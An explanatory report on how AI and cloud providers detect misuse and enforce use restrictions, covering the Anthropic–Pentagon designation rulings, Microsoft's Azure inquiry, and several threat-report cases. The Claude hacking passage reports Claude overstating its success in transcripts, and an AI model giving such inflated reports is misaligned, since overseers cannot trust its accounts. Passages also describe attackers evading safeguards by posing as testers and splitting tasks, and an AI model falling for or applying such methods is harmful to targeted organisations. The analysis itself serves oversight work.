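### What terms do other developers face?

The department wants similar terms from every AI supplier. On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into all contracts for AI services. In a meeting on 24 February, he told Anthropic that none of the department's many other vendors had raised the same concerns. OpenAI said it had asked the department to offer its terms to all AI companies.

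Hegseth's order covers what customers may do with a model, but not who runs it or whether its developer can read the prompts. Two companies could therefore accept the same clause and differ greatly in how much of their models' use they can see.

A developer that accepts the clause without further limits has given up most of its own rules, so the only violations monitoring could reveal are illegal uses. Even if it could see every prompt, the developer might struggle to recognise an illegal use, because the legality of a military operation can depend on secret orders and legal opinions that the developer is unlikely to have.

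### Seeing and controlling

A developer sees a use if it can find out what the customer is doing, and controls the use if it can change or stop what the customer is doing. Developers of hosted services often have both abilities, but it is possible to have one without the other. For example, a model's trained refusals can stop a request without anyone at the company knowing. A log lets someone discover a forbidden use but doesn't stop it.

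In court, Anthropic had to show that it could not interfere with the military's use of Claude, whereas AI companies usually want to show that they can detect and stop misuse. In a four-page memo, the government's main justification for the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it believed the department had crossed one of the company's red lines. He also feared hidden "backdoors" and a gradual "drift" in the model's behaviour as Anthropic added new data.

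Anthropic's executives replied that a deployed model is static and that the company cannot access it. The government did not contest this, and its lawyers shifted to the narrower argument that a future version of Claude might contain harmful changes that were hard to find. Lin answered that the department tests each version and chooses when to install it. She added that many other technology suppliers could also try to hide something in an update.

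The government's remaining claim was that it could no longer trust Anthropic. Lin ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism and that the government had denied the company a fair chance to respond. She also found that the company did not fit the statute, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". Under her ruling, the department could still choose another AI supplier.

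Isolating the network kept Anthropic from interfering with the military's use of its model, but it also kept Anthropic from checking whether the military followed its restrictions. OpenAI's agreement appears to give the company more oversight and the military less protection from interference. OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack and can update its classifiers while the military is using the model. If those classifiers can block requests, they could interrupt an operation, which is close to what Michael feared from Anthropic.

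The department accepted OpenAI's arrangement in the same week that it declared Anthropic a risk. This suggests a vendor's technical ability to interfere was not the deciding factor. An obvious difference was that OpenAI had agreed in its contract to "all lawful purposes" and Anthropic had not.

### The appeals court's ruling

Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges under that law go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On 25 September 2026, the court upheld this designation by two votes to one.

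The 2018 law's definition of a supply chain risk is broader than the one Lin considered. Bot Mutiny reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read it to include the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product in order to "deny" its function. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, quotes the majority as defining "manipulate" as "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" as "to decline to grant or allow". On this reading, a company can be a supply chain risk even if it acts openly and means no harm.

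Anthropic told the court that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". The majority replied that Anthropic still shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". A model that nobody can alter soon becomes outdated, so the military would depend on Anthropic to replace it.

Judge Lin emphasised that Anthropic could not interfere with a model already in use, while the appeals court gave more weight to Anthropic's influence over the next model. Neither ruling depended on Anthropic being able to see what the military was doing.

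The appeals court also rejected Anthropic's free speech claim, finding that the department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, had argued at the hearing in May that a government unhappy with the model could just stop buying it. The majority accepted Hegseth's decision to make "a clean break" instead of examining how each contractor used Claude.

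Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She noted that the law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", and concluded that the word covers deliberate subversion by deception, so it would not apply to an honest company that openly enforces its contract. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Supporters of the government see a danger even if the supplier has no bad intent. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, criticised Lin's earlier decision for giving too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential AI supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". This concern is strongest when the supplier can stop the service or withhold a new model. It is weaker when the supplier can't check whether a restriction is followed, although commanders who take their contracts seriously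 might still hesitate to break it.

The majority's definition could also create problems for companies that monitor more closely. A developer that runs classifiers on a military system and can update them to block requests seems to "control" the product and "deny" some of its functions more directly than Anthropic did. The department has shown no sign of treating OpenAI as a risk, but OpenAI's safeguards may now depend on the department tolerating them.

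The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law, so only one of the two designations remains in force. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Clearinghouse's record of the case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, still listed it as ongoing in mid-November.

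On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing. The full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

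## How have providers actually found misuse?

Microsoft's inquiries into the Israeli military's use of Azure are the best-documented case of a cloud company investigating a customer without reading the customer's files. Microsoft found no evidence of a violation in its first review. A detailed press report prompted a second review, in which the company found enough evidence to cut off some services.

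### Microsoft's May 2025 review

In *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war*, Biesecker, Burke and Mednick (2025) of the Associated Press (AP) recount the agency's report that February that the Israeli military's use of commercial AI products rose nearly 200-fold after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The AP had also reported that the military used Azure to transcribe and translate intelligence from mass surveillance, which it could compare with the output of its own AI targeting systems.

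When a military's use of a provider's products rises at the start of a war, the rise is probably related to the war. But a ratio doesn't show how much the military used the products before or after, and soldiers can use translation software to look for hostages as well as to choose targets.

After press reports and concerns from employees, Microsoft carried out an internal review and hired an outside firm. Microsoft (2025) said on 15 May that the reviewers had interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents, and found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to target or harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken the company's terms.

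The review did not cover the ministry's own servers or its government cloud, which Microsoft cannot see. That was a large omission, because Microsoft noted that militaries typically use their own or defence contractors' software for surveillance and operations. If the military ran a targeting program on its own servers, the review would have missed it, even if the program used data stored in Azure.

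Microsoft did not name the outside firm or publish its report. According to Biesecker and colleagues, it also did not say whether the reviewers had consulted the Israeli military, and declined to answer the AP's written questions about how its AI models helped process intelligence. Outsiders therefore had little basis for judging whether the reviewers who found "no evidence" had looked in the right places.

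### What journalists learned from leaks

On 6 August, *The Guardian*, *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* published a joint investigation. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* cites 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, as well as leaked Microsoft documents obtained by *The Guardian*. It reports that Unit 8200, Israel's electronic eavesdropping agency, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls in a separate area of Azure that Microsoft engineers had worked with the unit to build.

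The leaked documents gave the figure of 11,500 terabytes in the Netherlands and put smaller amounts in Ireland and Israel. They also described daily contact between Microsoft and Unit 8200, and a forecast that the partnership would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. The unit had told Microsoft it intended to move up to 70% of its data to Azure, including secret and top secret material.

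But dozens of Israeli army units bought cloud services from Microsoft, so the journalists could not tell how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200. The storage figures also did not show what was in the files, so the journalists relied on Israeli sources, who described the recordings. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza.

An intelligence source also said that the unit had given executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary fairly clear hints, telling them that it was running out of storage space and that the files were audio.

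Microsoft denied knowing about any surveillance of civilians. It told *The Guardian* that it had "no information" about the kind of data the military planned to store, according to *Media response*, a statement from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which tracks companies' human rights records. Microsoft also said that its work with Unit 8200 concerned cybersecurity, and that its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had attended only ten minutes of a 2021 meeting with the unit's commander. The source's account and Microsoft's denial could both be broadly accurate if employees in Israel understood the project but those at headquarters did not.

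The Israeli military issued its own denial, telling +972 Magazine that Microsoft had never worked with it to store or process data. That is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement in May that it sold the defence ministry cloud and AI services, including translation. If Microsoft had relied on its customer's answer, it might have dropped the matter.

### What could business records establish?

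On 15 August Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling, assisted by a technical consulting firm, to examine what Microsoft called "additional and precise allegations". Smith announced the results six weeks later.

The investigators had only Microsoft's business records, which can test some parts of the journalists' account much better than others:

| Allegation | Could business records test it? | What Microsoft has confirmed |
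|---|---|---|
| The military stored large amounts of data in the Netherlands | Yes, from bills and records of storage use | The ministry used Azure storage there |
| It used Microsoft's AI services | Yes, from bills and usage records | The ministry used them |
| Microsoft employees knew what the unit planned to store | Partly, if they discussed it in writing | Nothing |
| The files contained civilians' phone calls | Only indirectly, for example if an email described them | Nothing specific |
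| The unit used the calls to plan airstrikes | Hardly, because the planning took place inside the military | Nothing |

Microsoft appears to have gone further in private. Davies and Abraham (2025), in *Israel/OPT*, reported that the company had informed Israeli officials that Unit 8200 was in breach of Microsoft's terms because it kept the surveillance data in Azure. The investigators may have found undisclosed emails or messages describing the recordings. Or Microsoft may have decided that a detailed press report, together with matching records of storage and AI use, was enough to act on.

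Microsoft also gave the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms. This put the burden of proof on the customer, which knew what was in the files. Microsoft did not disclose whether the ministry explained its use.

The company probably had many of the relevant records in May. The leaked documents included material from 2022 and 2023, and a customer is unlikely to have moved 11,500 terabytes to the Netherlands between mid-May and July. The investigators in August knew the military unit, the country and the type of file, so they could search emails for the unit's name and look up its subscriptions. The reviewers in May had a much broader question about harm in Gaza.

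Employees in Israel may also have told headquarters too little. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) cites a report in the Israeli newspaper *Globes* that Microsoft had investigated whether its Israeli subsidiary was transparent about the ministry's use of its systems. The head of the subsidiary stepped down in May 2026 after the investigation. According to *The Guardian*, the inquiry also considered whether employees in Israel felt divided loyalties. Microsoft's published summary mentions neither the departure nor divided loyalties.

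### How the inquiry ended

Microsoft closed the inquiry on 4 June 2026 with the same factual findings as in September. Alongside new checks before it signs national security contracts, the company promised to change how it oversees employees who hold security clearances from foreign governments (Davies and Abraham, 2026, *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures*). Such an employee may know what a customer is doing but be forbidden to tell a manager who lacks the same clearance. Microsoft has also set up an internal channel, Trusted Technology Review, where employees can anonymously report suspected violations of its policies. These measures could help information reach headquarters without giving Microsoft more access to customer content.

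Unit 8200 had reportedly been storing calls on Azure since 2022, about three years before Microsoft intervened. Microsoft announced that it had disabled the services 50 days after the newspaper report. According to The Decoder, the data appeared to have left the Netherlands after the report, and sources had told *The Guardian* of plans to transfer it to AWS. Disabling the services ended Microsoft's part in the project, but the recordings probably still exist. If the unit did move them, Microsoft could no longer check their contents even with the ministry's permission.

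### A support request at Google

Support requests can reveal a customer's purpose sooner, because customers often have to explain what they are trying to do. The Washington Post's *Google helped Israeli military contractor with AI, whistleblower alleges* (February 2026) described a confidential complaint that a former Google employee filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in August 2025.

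Internal documents attached to the complaint describe a support request that Google's cloud division received in July 2024 from an Israeli military email address. The sender's name matched that of an employee of CloudEx, an Israeli technology company that the complaint calls a military contractor. The sender wanted Google's Gemini model to identify drones, armoured vehicles, soldiers and other objects in aerial video more reliably. Google's support staff made suggestions and ran internal tests. After several messages, the sender reported that the problem had resolved itself.

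The whistleblower argued that Google had broken its own AI principles, which at the time ruled out using its AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. Those principles were promises about Google's conduct, whereas an acceptable use policy restricts the customer. The complaint alleges that Google misled investors by acting against principles it had also cited in official filings. (Google dropped the pledges on weapons and surveillance in February 2025.)

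Google denied breaking its principles. It said it had answered a general question with standard help-desk information and given no further technical help. The documents mention internal tests, which suggests that employees did somewhat more than send a standard reply, though support staff might test any customer's problem in the same way.

Google also argued that the account spent less than "a couple hundred dollars" a month on AI products, too little for any meaningful use. The newspaper noted that Google's separate video analysis service tracks objects free for the first 1,000 minutes and then charges 15 cents a minute. At that price, $200 would buy about 1,333 more minutes, for a total of roughly 39 hours of video. That is enough to test a system or examine footage from several flights, but far too little to monitor a territory continuously. The request concerned Gemini, which may have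 cost more or less. Google's figure covers only the account that sent the request, and the same organisation could have used others.

The complaint links the video to Israel's operations in Gaza but cites no specific evidence for this. The request could have come from an engineer testing a product for a military customer. The SEC declined to comment, and a complaint doesn't automatically lead to an investigation.

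Without opening the customer's files, Google's support staff had a military email address and a list of the objects the sender wanted the model to find. According to the complaint, the sender had also copied in an employee who worked on the Israeli military's Google Cloud account. Google had expected to see very little of how Israel used its cloud under the Nimbus contract, but it received this information in an ordinary support request.

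The public learned of the request about 19 months after Google received it. A support engineer's job is to fix the problem, and nothing in the published account suggests that anyone referred the request to the people responsible for the AI principles. A provider could train its staff to refer such requests. But a customer with its own skilled engineers, or one that describes the objects in its video as "vehicles and people", would reveal much less.

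### Anthropic and a state-linked hacking campaign

AI developers that host their own models can often read what a suspicious user typed, which can make their investigations much faster. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

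The group used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. It claimed to be testing defences for legitimate security companies, and it divided the operation into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate. These methods worked long enough for the campaign to start, but the group's sustained activity eventually triggered detection.

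Over the next ten days, Anthropic worked out the extent of the operation. It banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and shared information with the authorities. It then improved its classifiers and began prototyping systems to detect such attacks earlier.

Investigators used both customer content and usage metadata. The content included the group's instructions and Claude's work. The volume and timing of requests helped show how little of that work people were doing. At its peak, the operation made thousands of requests, several per second, which is faster than a person could type them. The imbalance between data input and text output also suggested that Claude was analysing stolen information rather than explaining things to a human reader. Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

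The transcripts were not fully reliable evidence because Claude sometimes overstated its success. For example, it reported obtaining passwords that did not work and presented public information as a discovery. An investigator who believed every claim would have counted too many break-ins. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions among the roughly 30 targets.

Anthropic could observe only the group's use of Claude, not any work the group may have done with another company's model or a model the group ran itself. The report gives the date of the detection but not of the group's first request, so readers cannot calculate how long the campaign went unnoticed.

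### Users who describe their own operations

OpenAI has learned about some operations because the people running them used ChatGPT for office work. OpenAI's February 2026 threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked the model to help plan a covert online campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused. The user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's models.

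The status reports also described a much larger effort to silence critics of the Chinese government, involving at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake social media accounts. The operators ran AI models locally, so OpenAI could not have seen the prompts to those models. OpenAI's investigators searched public websites and found activity consistent with some of the tactics in the reports.

In the same report, OpenAI describes a romance scam, probably based in Cambodia, that used ChatGPT and an automated chatbot. Some of the people involved asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer".

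Such admissions are useful but need checking, because an official reporting to a superior has a reason to exaggerate, as does a scammer reporting the day's takings. The scammers' prompts suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not independently verify those claims.

In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reported two more groups of accounts, both probably based in China. One posed as Americans and complained that data centres were raising electricity bills. The other criticised US tariffs and technology policy. OpenAI confirmed that the operators had used the text and images they generated by matching them with posts on X. It also saw that most of the posts received little or no attention.

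The first group had uploaded work reports that described how it built credible accounts and avoided detection by social media companies. OpenAI concluded that the group probably worked for a private company with Chinese provincial governments as clients. OpenAI knew less about the people behind the tariff campaign. They wrote in Simplified Chinese, hid their location and used terms common in China's public security system, but OpenAI could not establish which institution they belonged to.

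A user in the tariff group also asked ChatGPT to design a system that would collect social media posts by "key persons" and send warnings about them. A classifier can recognise that request as surveillance because the user described the system's purpose, which is missing from a request to translate one intercepted phone call.

Account details can also help providers find misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes ChatGPT accounts whose activity overlapped with that of hacking groups already reported by the security companies Proofpoint and Volexity. In at least one case, someone had registered an account with an email address that had reportedly sent phishing messages, which try to trick people into giving away passwords. OpenAI could match that address with outside reports without reading any prompts.

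### The stolen Azure credentials

When someone misuses a stolen account, the provider's records identify the account's owner, not the thief. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten people in a federal court in Virginia, accusing them of using stolen customer credentials to access its Azure OpenAI Service, which included the image generator DALL·E. According to CyberScoop, Microsoft did not then know their names or where they lived, and could identify them only by the websites and software they used.

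Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) explains that members of the group collected credentials that customers had left publicly exposed and resold access to the AI services, with instructions for producing forbidden material. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the defendants generated thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities made without their consent.

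Microsoft applied filters and abuse monitoring to the service, but the group had developed ways around its safeguards. The complaint also notes that some approved customers can have the filters or abuse monitoring modified. A thief who stole one of those customers' keys would presumably get the same exemptions.

The lawsuit produced much of the later evidence. The court let Microsoft seize a website important to the operation, and in January 2025 it unsealed the filings. Members of the group began speculating online about who the unnamed defendants were, and some emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame other members. The senders wanted to deflect suspicion, so Microsoft had reason to treat the emails cautiously, but the emails gave its investigators new leads.

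On 27 February Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names because of possible criminal investigations. The amended complaint added three newly discovered users who allegedly gained illegal access but did not appear to have made any forbidden images. A classifier that examined only their prompts and images would have had nothing to flag, even though they were using someone else's account.

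Theft of this kind has continued. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who spent about three weeks attacking other organisations with a key stolen from a customer. In another case, an attacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, switching between them so that the requests blended in with the owners' own. An investigator who looked up the account behind a stolen key would at first have found the key owner's name, address and payment history.

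### Which records led to which findings?

| Case | First tip | Records examined | Delay | Finding | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli military and Azure | Press reports; the August 2025 report gave the decisive details | Business records and records of service use; no customer content | About three years after storage reportedly began; 50 days after the August report | Support for parts of the report | Microsoft disabled some services |
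| Google and the drone video | A support request, made public through a whistleblower | Support messages and internal documents | About 19 months from the request to publication | Disputed; Google denies breaking its principles | No enforcement action reported |
| Hacking campaign using Claude | Sustained suspicious activity | Prompts, responses and usage patterns | Start date not published; ten-day investigation | About 30 targets and a handful of confirmed break-ins | Anthropic banned the accounts and notified victims |
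| Influence campaigns reported by OpenAI in June 2026 | Not published | Prompts, uploaded reports and public social media posts | Not published | Two campaigns, probably based in China | OpenAI banned the accounts |
| Stolen Azure credentials | Not given in Microsoft's announcement | Evidence about the group's software and websites, online discussions and emails to lawyers | Just over two months from the lawsuit to naming defendants | An alleged network selling access to stolen accounts | Microsoft seized a website and sued |

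In most of these cases, the clearest evidence of purpose came from what people wrote or said. An Israeli intelligence source explained what the audio files were, an engineer listed the objects in a video, and a propagandist uploaded a work report. Usage metadata was more useful for checking such accounts. Microsoft could compare the reported storage with its billing records, and Anthropic could use the speed of requests to estimate how much of the work was automated.

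The hosted-model investigations also examined users' activity in more detail. Anthropic could read the hackers' instructions, whereas Microsoft had promised not to open the ministry's files. The comparison is not entirely fair to Microsoft, which was investigating a large customer that its own employees had worked with closely. A hacker with an ordinary AI account has far less bargaining power than a defence ministry, and the developer loses little by banning the account.

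### How much do published cases miss?

Companies can publish only the misuse they have found, and they don't publish all of that. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases for its September 2026 report, and that they are not typical. A developer that reports ten operations may have missed two similar ones or a thousand. Readers can't tell from the report how many the developer missed, or how many innocent customers it suspected.

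The known cases are also likely to involve careless people. Someone who tells ChatGPT that he is a scammer is easier to catch than someone who asks only for translations, and an attacker who sends several requests a second is easier to catch than one who spreads them over a month. A developer that judged its classifiers only by the operations they caught would overestimate how well they worked against careful opponents.

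Companies also have an incentive to publish cases that make them look vigilant, such as banning foreign hackers, and to withhold embarrassing ones, such as their own staff helping a customer break the rules. The Azure and Google cases reached the public through leaks and a whistleblower. Journalists are selective too, because they need sources willing to talk and a subject readers care about. A government that receives little international attention could use cloud storage in the same way for years without anyone leaking a document about it.

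Under zero data retention (ZDR), a developer cannot go back through months of a customer's status reports. If the customer runs the model itself, the developer receives no prompts. The lack of published cases of misuse by these customers is therefore weak evidence that they follow the rules.

Developers could estimate some of what they miss by comparing their results with those of outside investigators. Suppose a developer finds 40 hacking operations on its service in a year, and security companies working independently find 20, ten of which the developer also found. The developer has caught half of the operations that the security companies found. If it caught the same share of all operations, there were about 80 in total and it missed 40. The true total would be higher if the developer and the security companies tended to catch the same careless groups.

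A developer could also hire testers to imitate misuse through ordinary accounts, without telling its investigators, and count how many of the testers they caught. This would measure detection only for the kinds of misuse that the testers thought of. It would also work only on services the developer can observe, which excludes a model that a ministry runs on its own isolated network.

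## Which use restrictions can a provider enforce?

A provider can fairly easily enforce a rule against using a hosted model to write ransomware, because the prompt and response contain most of the evidence. The user might be a security company with permission to test a client's defences, but the provider can ask to see that permission.

Other rules depend on what the customer intends or does later. A provider can't tell from a translated phone call why someone recorded it, or from a list of suggested targets whether an officer will review it before anyone fires.

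### Four restrictions under five arrangements

The table lists possible evidence of a violation, including evidence that only the customer or an outsider would have. Resale to a barred customer means passing on access to someone the provider refuses to serve or cannot legally serve, such as a company under sanctions.

| Arrangement | Writing malware | Mass surveillance | Autonomous weapons | Resale to a barred customer |
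|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model with logs | The request and the code | Many translated private calls, but not who authorised the recordings | Requests to choose targets, but not whether an officer reviewed the answers | Account, payment and login details; prompts that reveal the real user |
| Hosted model with zero retention | Classifier scores, but no text to reread | Request volumes; a score if a classifier looks for surveillance | A score if a classifier looks for targeting | Account, payment and login details |
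| Rented servers | Complaints from victims; traffic to the machines under attack | Storage volumes, purchases of transcription services, support requests | Contracts or support requests that mention weapons | Account, payment and login details |
| Classified network | The customer's own logs | The customer's logs and legal authorisations; contractors' remarks; leaks | The customer's records of who approved each strike | The operator's list of authorised users |
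| Open-weight model | A copy of the malware, if someone finds one | Leaks, procurement notices, research papers | Procurement notices; a captured weapon with the model on it | At most, a record of the download |

For mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, no arrangement gives the provider all the evidence it needs.

Malware usually has to leave the attacker's machines to do harm, so victims may find a copy even if the AI developer has no records. The copy may not show who made the malware or which model they used.

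A provider can often enforce a ban on resale using business records and usage metadata, because the ban concerns who the customer is. If a ten-person design studio rents 2,000 GPUs, pays through a company in a second country and logs in mostly from a third, the provider could suspect, without reading the studio's files, that it is buying for someone else.

### Is a rule that nobody can check worth having?

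If a provider can't detect violations of a use restriction, customers risk little by breaking it. Only honest customers comply, and they give up useful work by doing so. The public may also assume that somebody is checking. The restriction may make it easier for the provider to sell to a risky customer, because the provider can blame the customer if a forbidden use is discovered.

A provider can act on a rule even if it can't check compliance itself. Microsoft never opened the Israeli defence ministry's files, but its ban on mass surveillance gave it grounds to disable services after journalists supplied the information it lacked. Such a rule is useful even when the contract already lets the provider leave on 30 days' notice, because the provider can act sooner and has a defence if the customer sues. Most of that benefit disappears if the contract forbids suspension, as the Project Nimbus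 contract reportedly does.

A provider could also sue a customer for breaking a rule, though few companies would sue a government they hope to keep as a customer. People harmed by the customer usually can't enforce the contract, so some campaigners have argued that the provider is liable. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Coalition of international legal groups send joint letter to Microsoft* (2025) describes a notice from seven organisations warning Microsoft and its executives of potential liability for aiding and abetting atrocities in Gaza. Such a warning makes it harder for a company to claim it didn't know of the risk. Microsoft's ban on mass surveillance could help claimants argue that the company foresaw the danger, or help the company argue that it tried to prevent it.

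Employees can cite a rule when they report a project or refuse to work on it. Access Now's *Joint letter to Microsoft regarding Israeli military use of Azure cloud*, which five rights groups sent in May 2026, cites an estimate that Microsoft gave Israeli intelligence units 19,000 hours of engineering support during the war. That is roughly a year's work for ten people, any of whom might have noticed what the units were doing. However, employees who support a customer's work are less likely to report it, and Ynet's *Microsoft changes its human rights policy* reports that several employees who managed projects with Unit 8200 had served in the unit or were still reservists in it.

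Whistleblowers may also lack legal protection. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) protects employees of the most advanced AI developers only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and they reasonably believe they are revealing a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. A support engineer who discovered that a customer was recording a whole population's calls would probably not qualify, though California's general whistleblower law might apply. Earlier drafts of New York's equivalent, the RAISE Act, included whistleblower protections, but the final version dropped them, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

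A rule that the provider can't check therefore usually has little effect until somebody else supplies evidence that a customer broke it. A company that presents such a rule as a safeguard overstates its effect.

### The case for more scrutiny

The signatories of the May 2026 letter were Access Now, Amnesty International, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), Fight for the Future and the Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh. Several rights groups had already written to Microsoft privately in September 2025 and published that letter in October, as Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft Should Avoid Contributing to Rights Abuses* (2025) recounts. The 2026 signatories said Microsoft had not answered their earlier questions. They made four demands:

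- publish the full findings of the investigation, including which units and services it covered
- suspend business with Israeli government bodies where evidence shows that it contributes to grave abuses
- remove Microsoft's tools and knowledge from those bodies so that they cannot use what remains in abuses
- examine all related contracts and stop any assistance that supports surveillance, security or military activities, by Israel or any other state committing mass human rights violations.

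They also asked Microsoft to answer nine questions by 15 May, including what business it still did with Unit 8200, whether it had restricted the military's access to AI services, and how it would compensate Palestinians harmed with its help.

The groups argue that Microsoft had plenty of warning. They cite leaked documents indicating that the Israeli military's monthly use of Azure's AI tools in March 2024 was 64 times its level in September 2023. Such an increase would justify asking the customer about it, though it doesn't prove abuse.

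Some of the disputed services are also visible to the public. The letter says that Azure hosts Al-Munaseq, an app through which Israeli authorities manage Palestinians' permits for work, family visits and medical care. The groups object that it collects more personal data than the permits require. Because Palestinians use the app, Microsoft could investigate this complaint without opening the ministry's files.

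EFF argues that a company's human rights commitments should have "operational consequences", and that saying customers may use a service however they like is an ethical failing. It said Microsoft had responded better than Google and Amazon, but criticised Microsoft for not disclosing exactly which services it had suspended.

Microsoft's summary of 4 June met only part of the first demand, because Microsoft did not name the disabled services or the unit involved. The company also confirmed that it still supplied the ministry with software, professional services, and cloud and AI services, including translation. Investors had put less pressure on the company than the rights groups had. The National reports that in December 2025 shareholders rejected a proposal for Microsoft to assess how well its human rights checks worked.

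### The case against

In his message to employees, Smith defended Microsoft's refusal to open customers' files by saying that privacy is a fundamental right and that customers' trust has business value. A company willing to search a ministry's files for evidence of surveillance could also search a newspaper's files for its sources. Searching could harm the victims of surveillance too, because someone at Microsoft would have to listen to the recordings to confirm that they contained private calls, invading the victims' privacy again.

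In their four demands, the rights groups ask Microsoft to disclose more, examine its contracts and stop supplying some customers. None of the demands requires Microsoft to read customer content, so the privacy objection is much stronger against searching files than against what the groups want.

Governments have another reason to resist inspection. A foreign company that examined their intelligence work would learn secrets that its own government might demand. Strict monitoring could also lead governments to run their own systems, where providers can observe even less, or choose a supplier with fewer objections. The Institute for Human Rights and Business's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* contrasts Microsoft with Palantir, which is proud of its ties with the Israeli military.

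A third objection is that private companies should not police governments. Executives answer to shareholders, not voters, and cannot compel a ministry to produce witnesses or secret legal orders. They may be stricter with an unpopular government or more lenient with one that spends a lot. But a company that supplies a military is already making a choice. Smith wrote that Microsoft was "not a government or a country" and, like any company, decided what to offer its customers. That argument supports a right to refuse a sale, a narrower power than inspecting how a state uses what it has bought.

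### Checking who the customer is

Identity checks help enforce rules about who may use a service. In January 2024, the U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) proposed requiring U.S. cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers who open or maintain accounts. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS* (2024), providers would also have had to report foreign transactions that could lead to the training of a large AI model useful for cyberattacks.

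The Department of Commerce's proposed rule combined requirements from two executive orders. The government rescinded the order behind the training reports in January 2025. The identity checks came from an older order, but the department did not finalise them either. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted.

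A newer US rule concerns who owns the customer. For years, a Chinese company that could not legally import advanced American chips could rent them in another country. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this gap to a 2009 opinion in which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that export controls did not cover providing computing power through the cloud. BIS reaffirmed that opinion in 2014.

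Since 19 November 2026, a company exporting or transferring such chips has needed a licence if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to certain foreign companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that these are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, another country under a US arms embargo, or Macau. The threshold for "significant" computing is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's maximum speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each value it processes. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs would reach it.

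The rule counts linked data centres together. It also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers after receiving the chips. Data centres that already served them above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence and may face future export restrictions if they don't.

Deliberate ignorance is a poor defence under this rule because "knowledge" in US export law includes being aware that something is highly probable, and authorities can infer that awareness from a company's efforts to avoid learning the facts. Data centre operators therefore have a reason to ask who owns their customers and to add up how much computing they supply, which they can do without reading prompts.

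A buyer could still hide behind a shell company or rent smaller amounts from several unconnected data centres. Identity checks also can't reveal a known customer's secret purpose. Microsoft, for example, knew that its customer was Israel's defence ministry.

### Reviewing contracts before signing them

A provider usually has more leverage before a customer has moved its data and come to depend on the service. It can ask whose data the customer plans to store, which units will use the service and whether it may audit them. If the customer refuses to answer, the provider can decline the sale.

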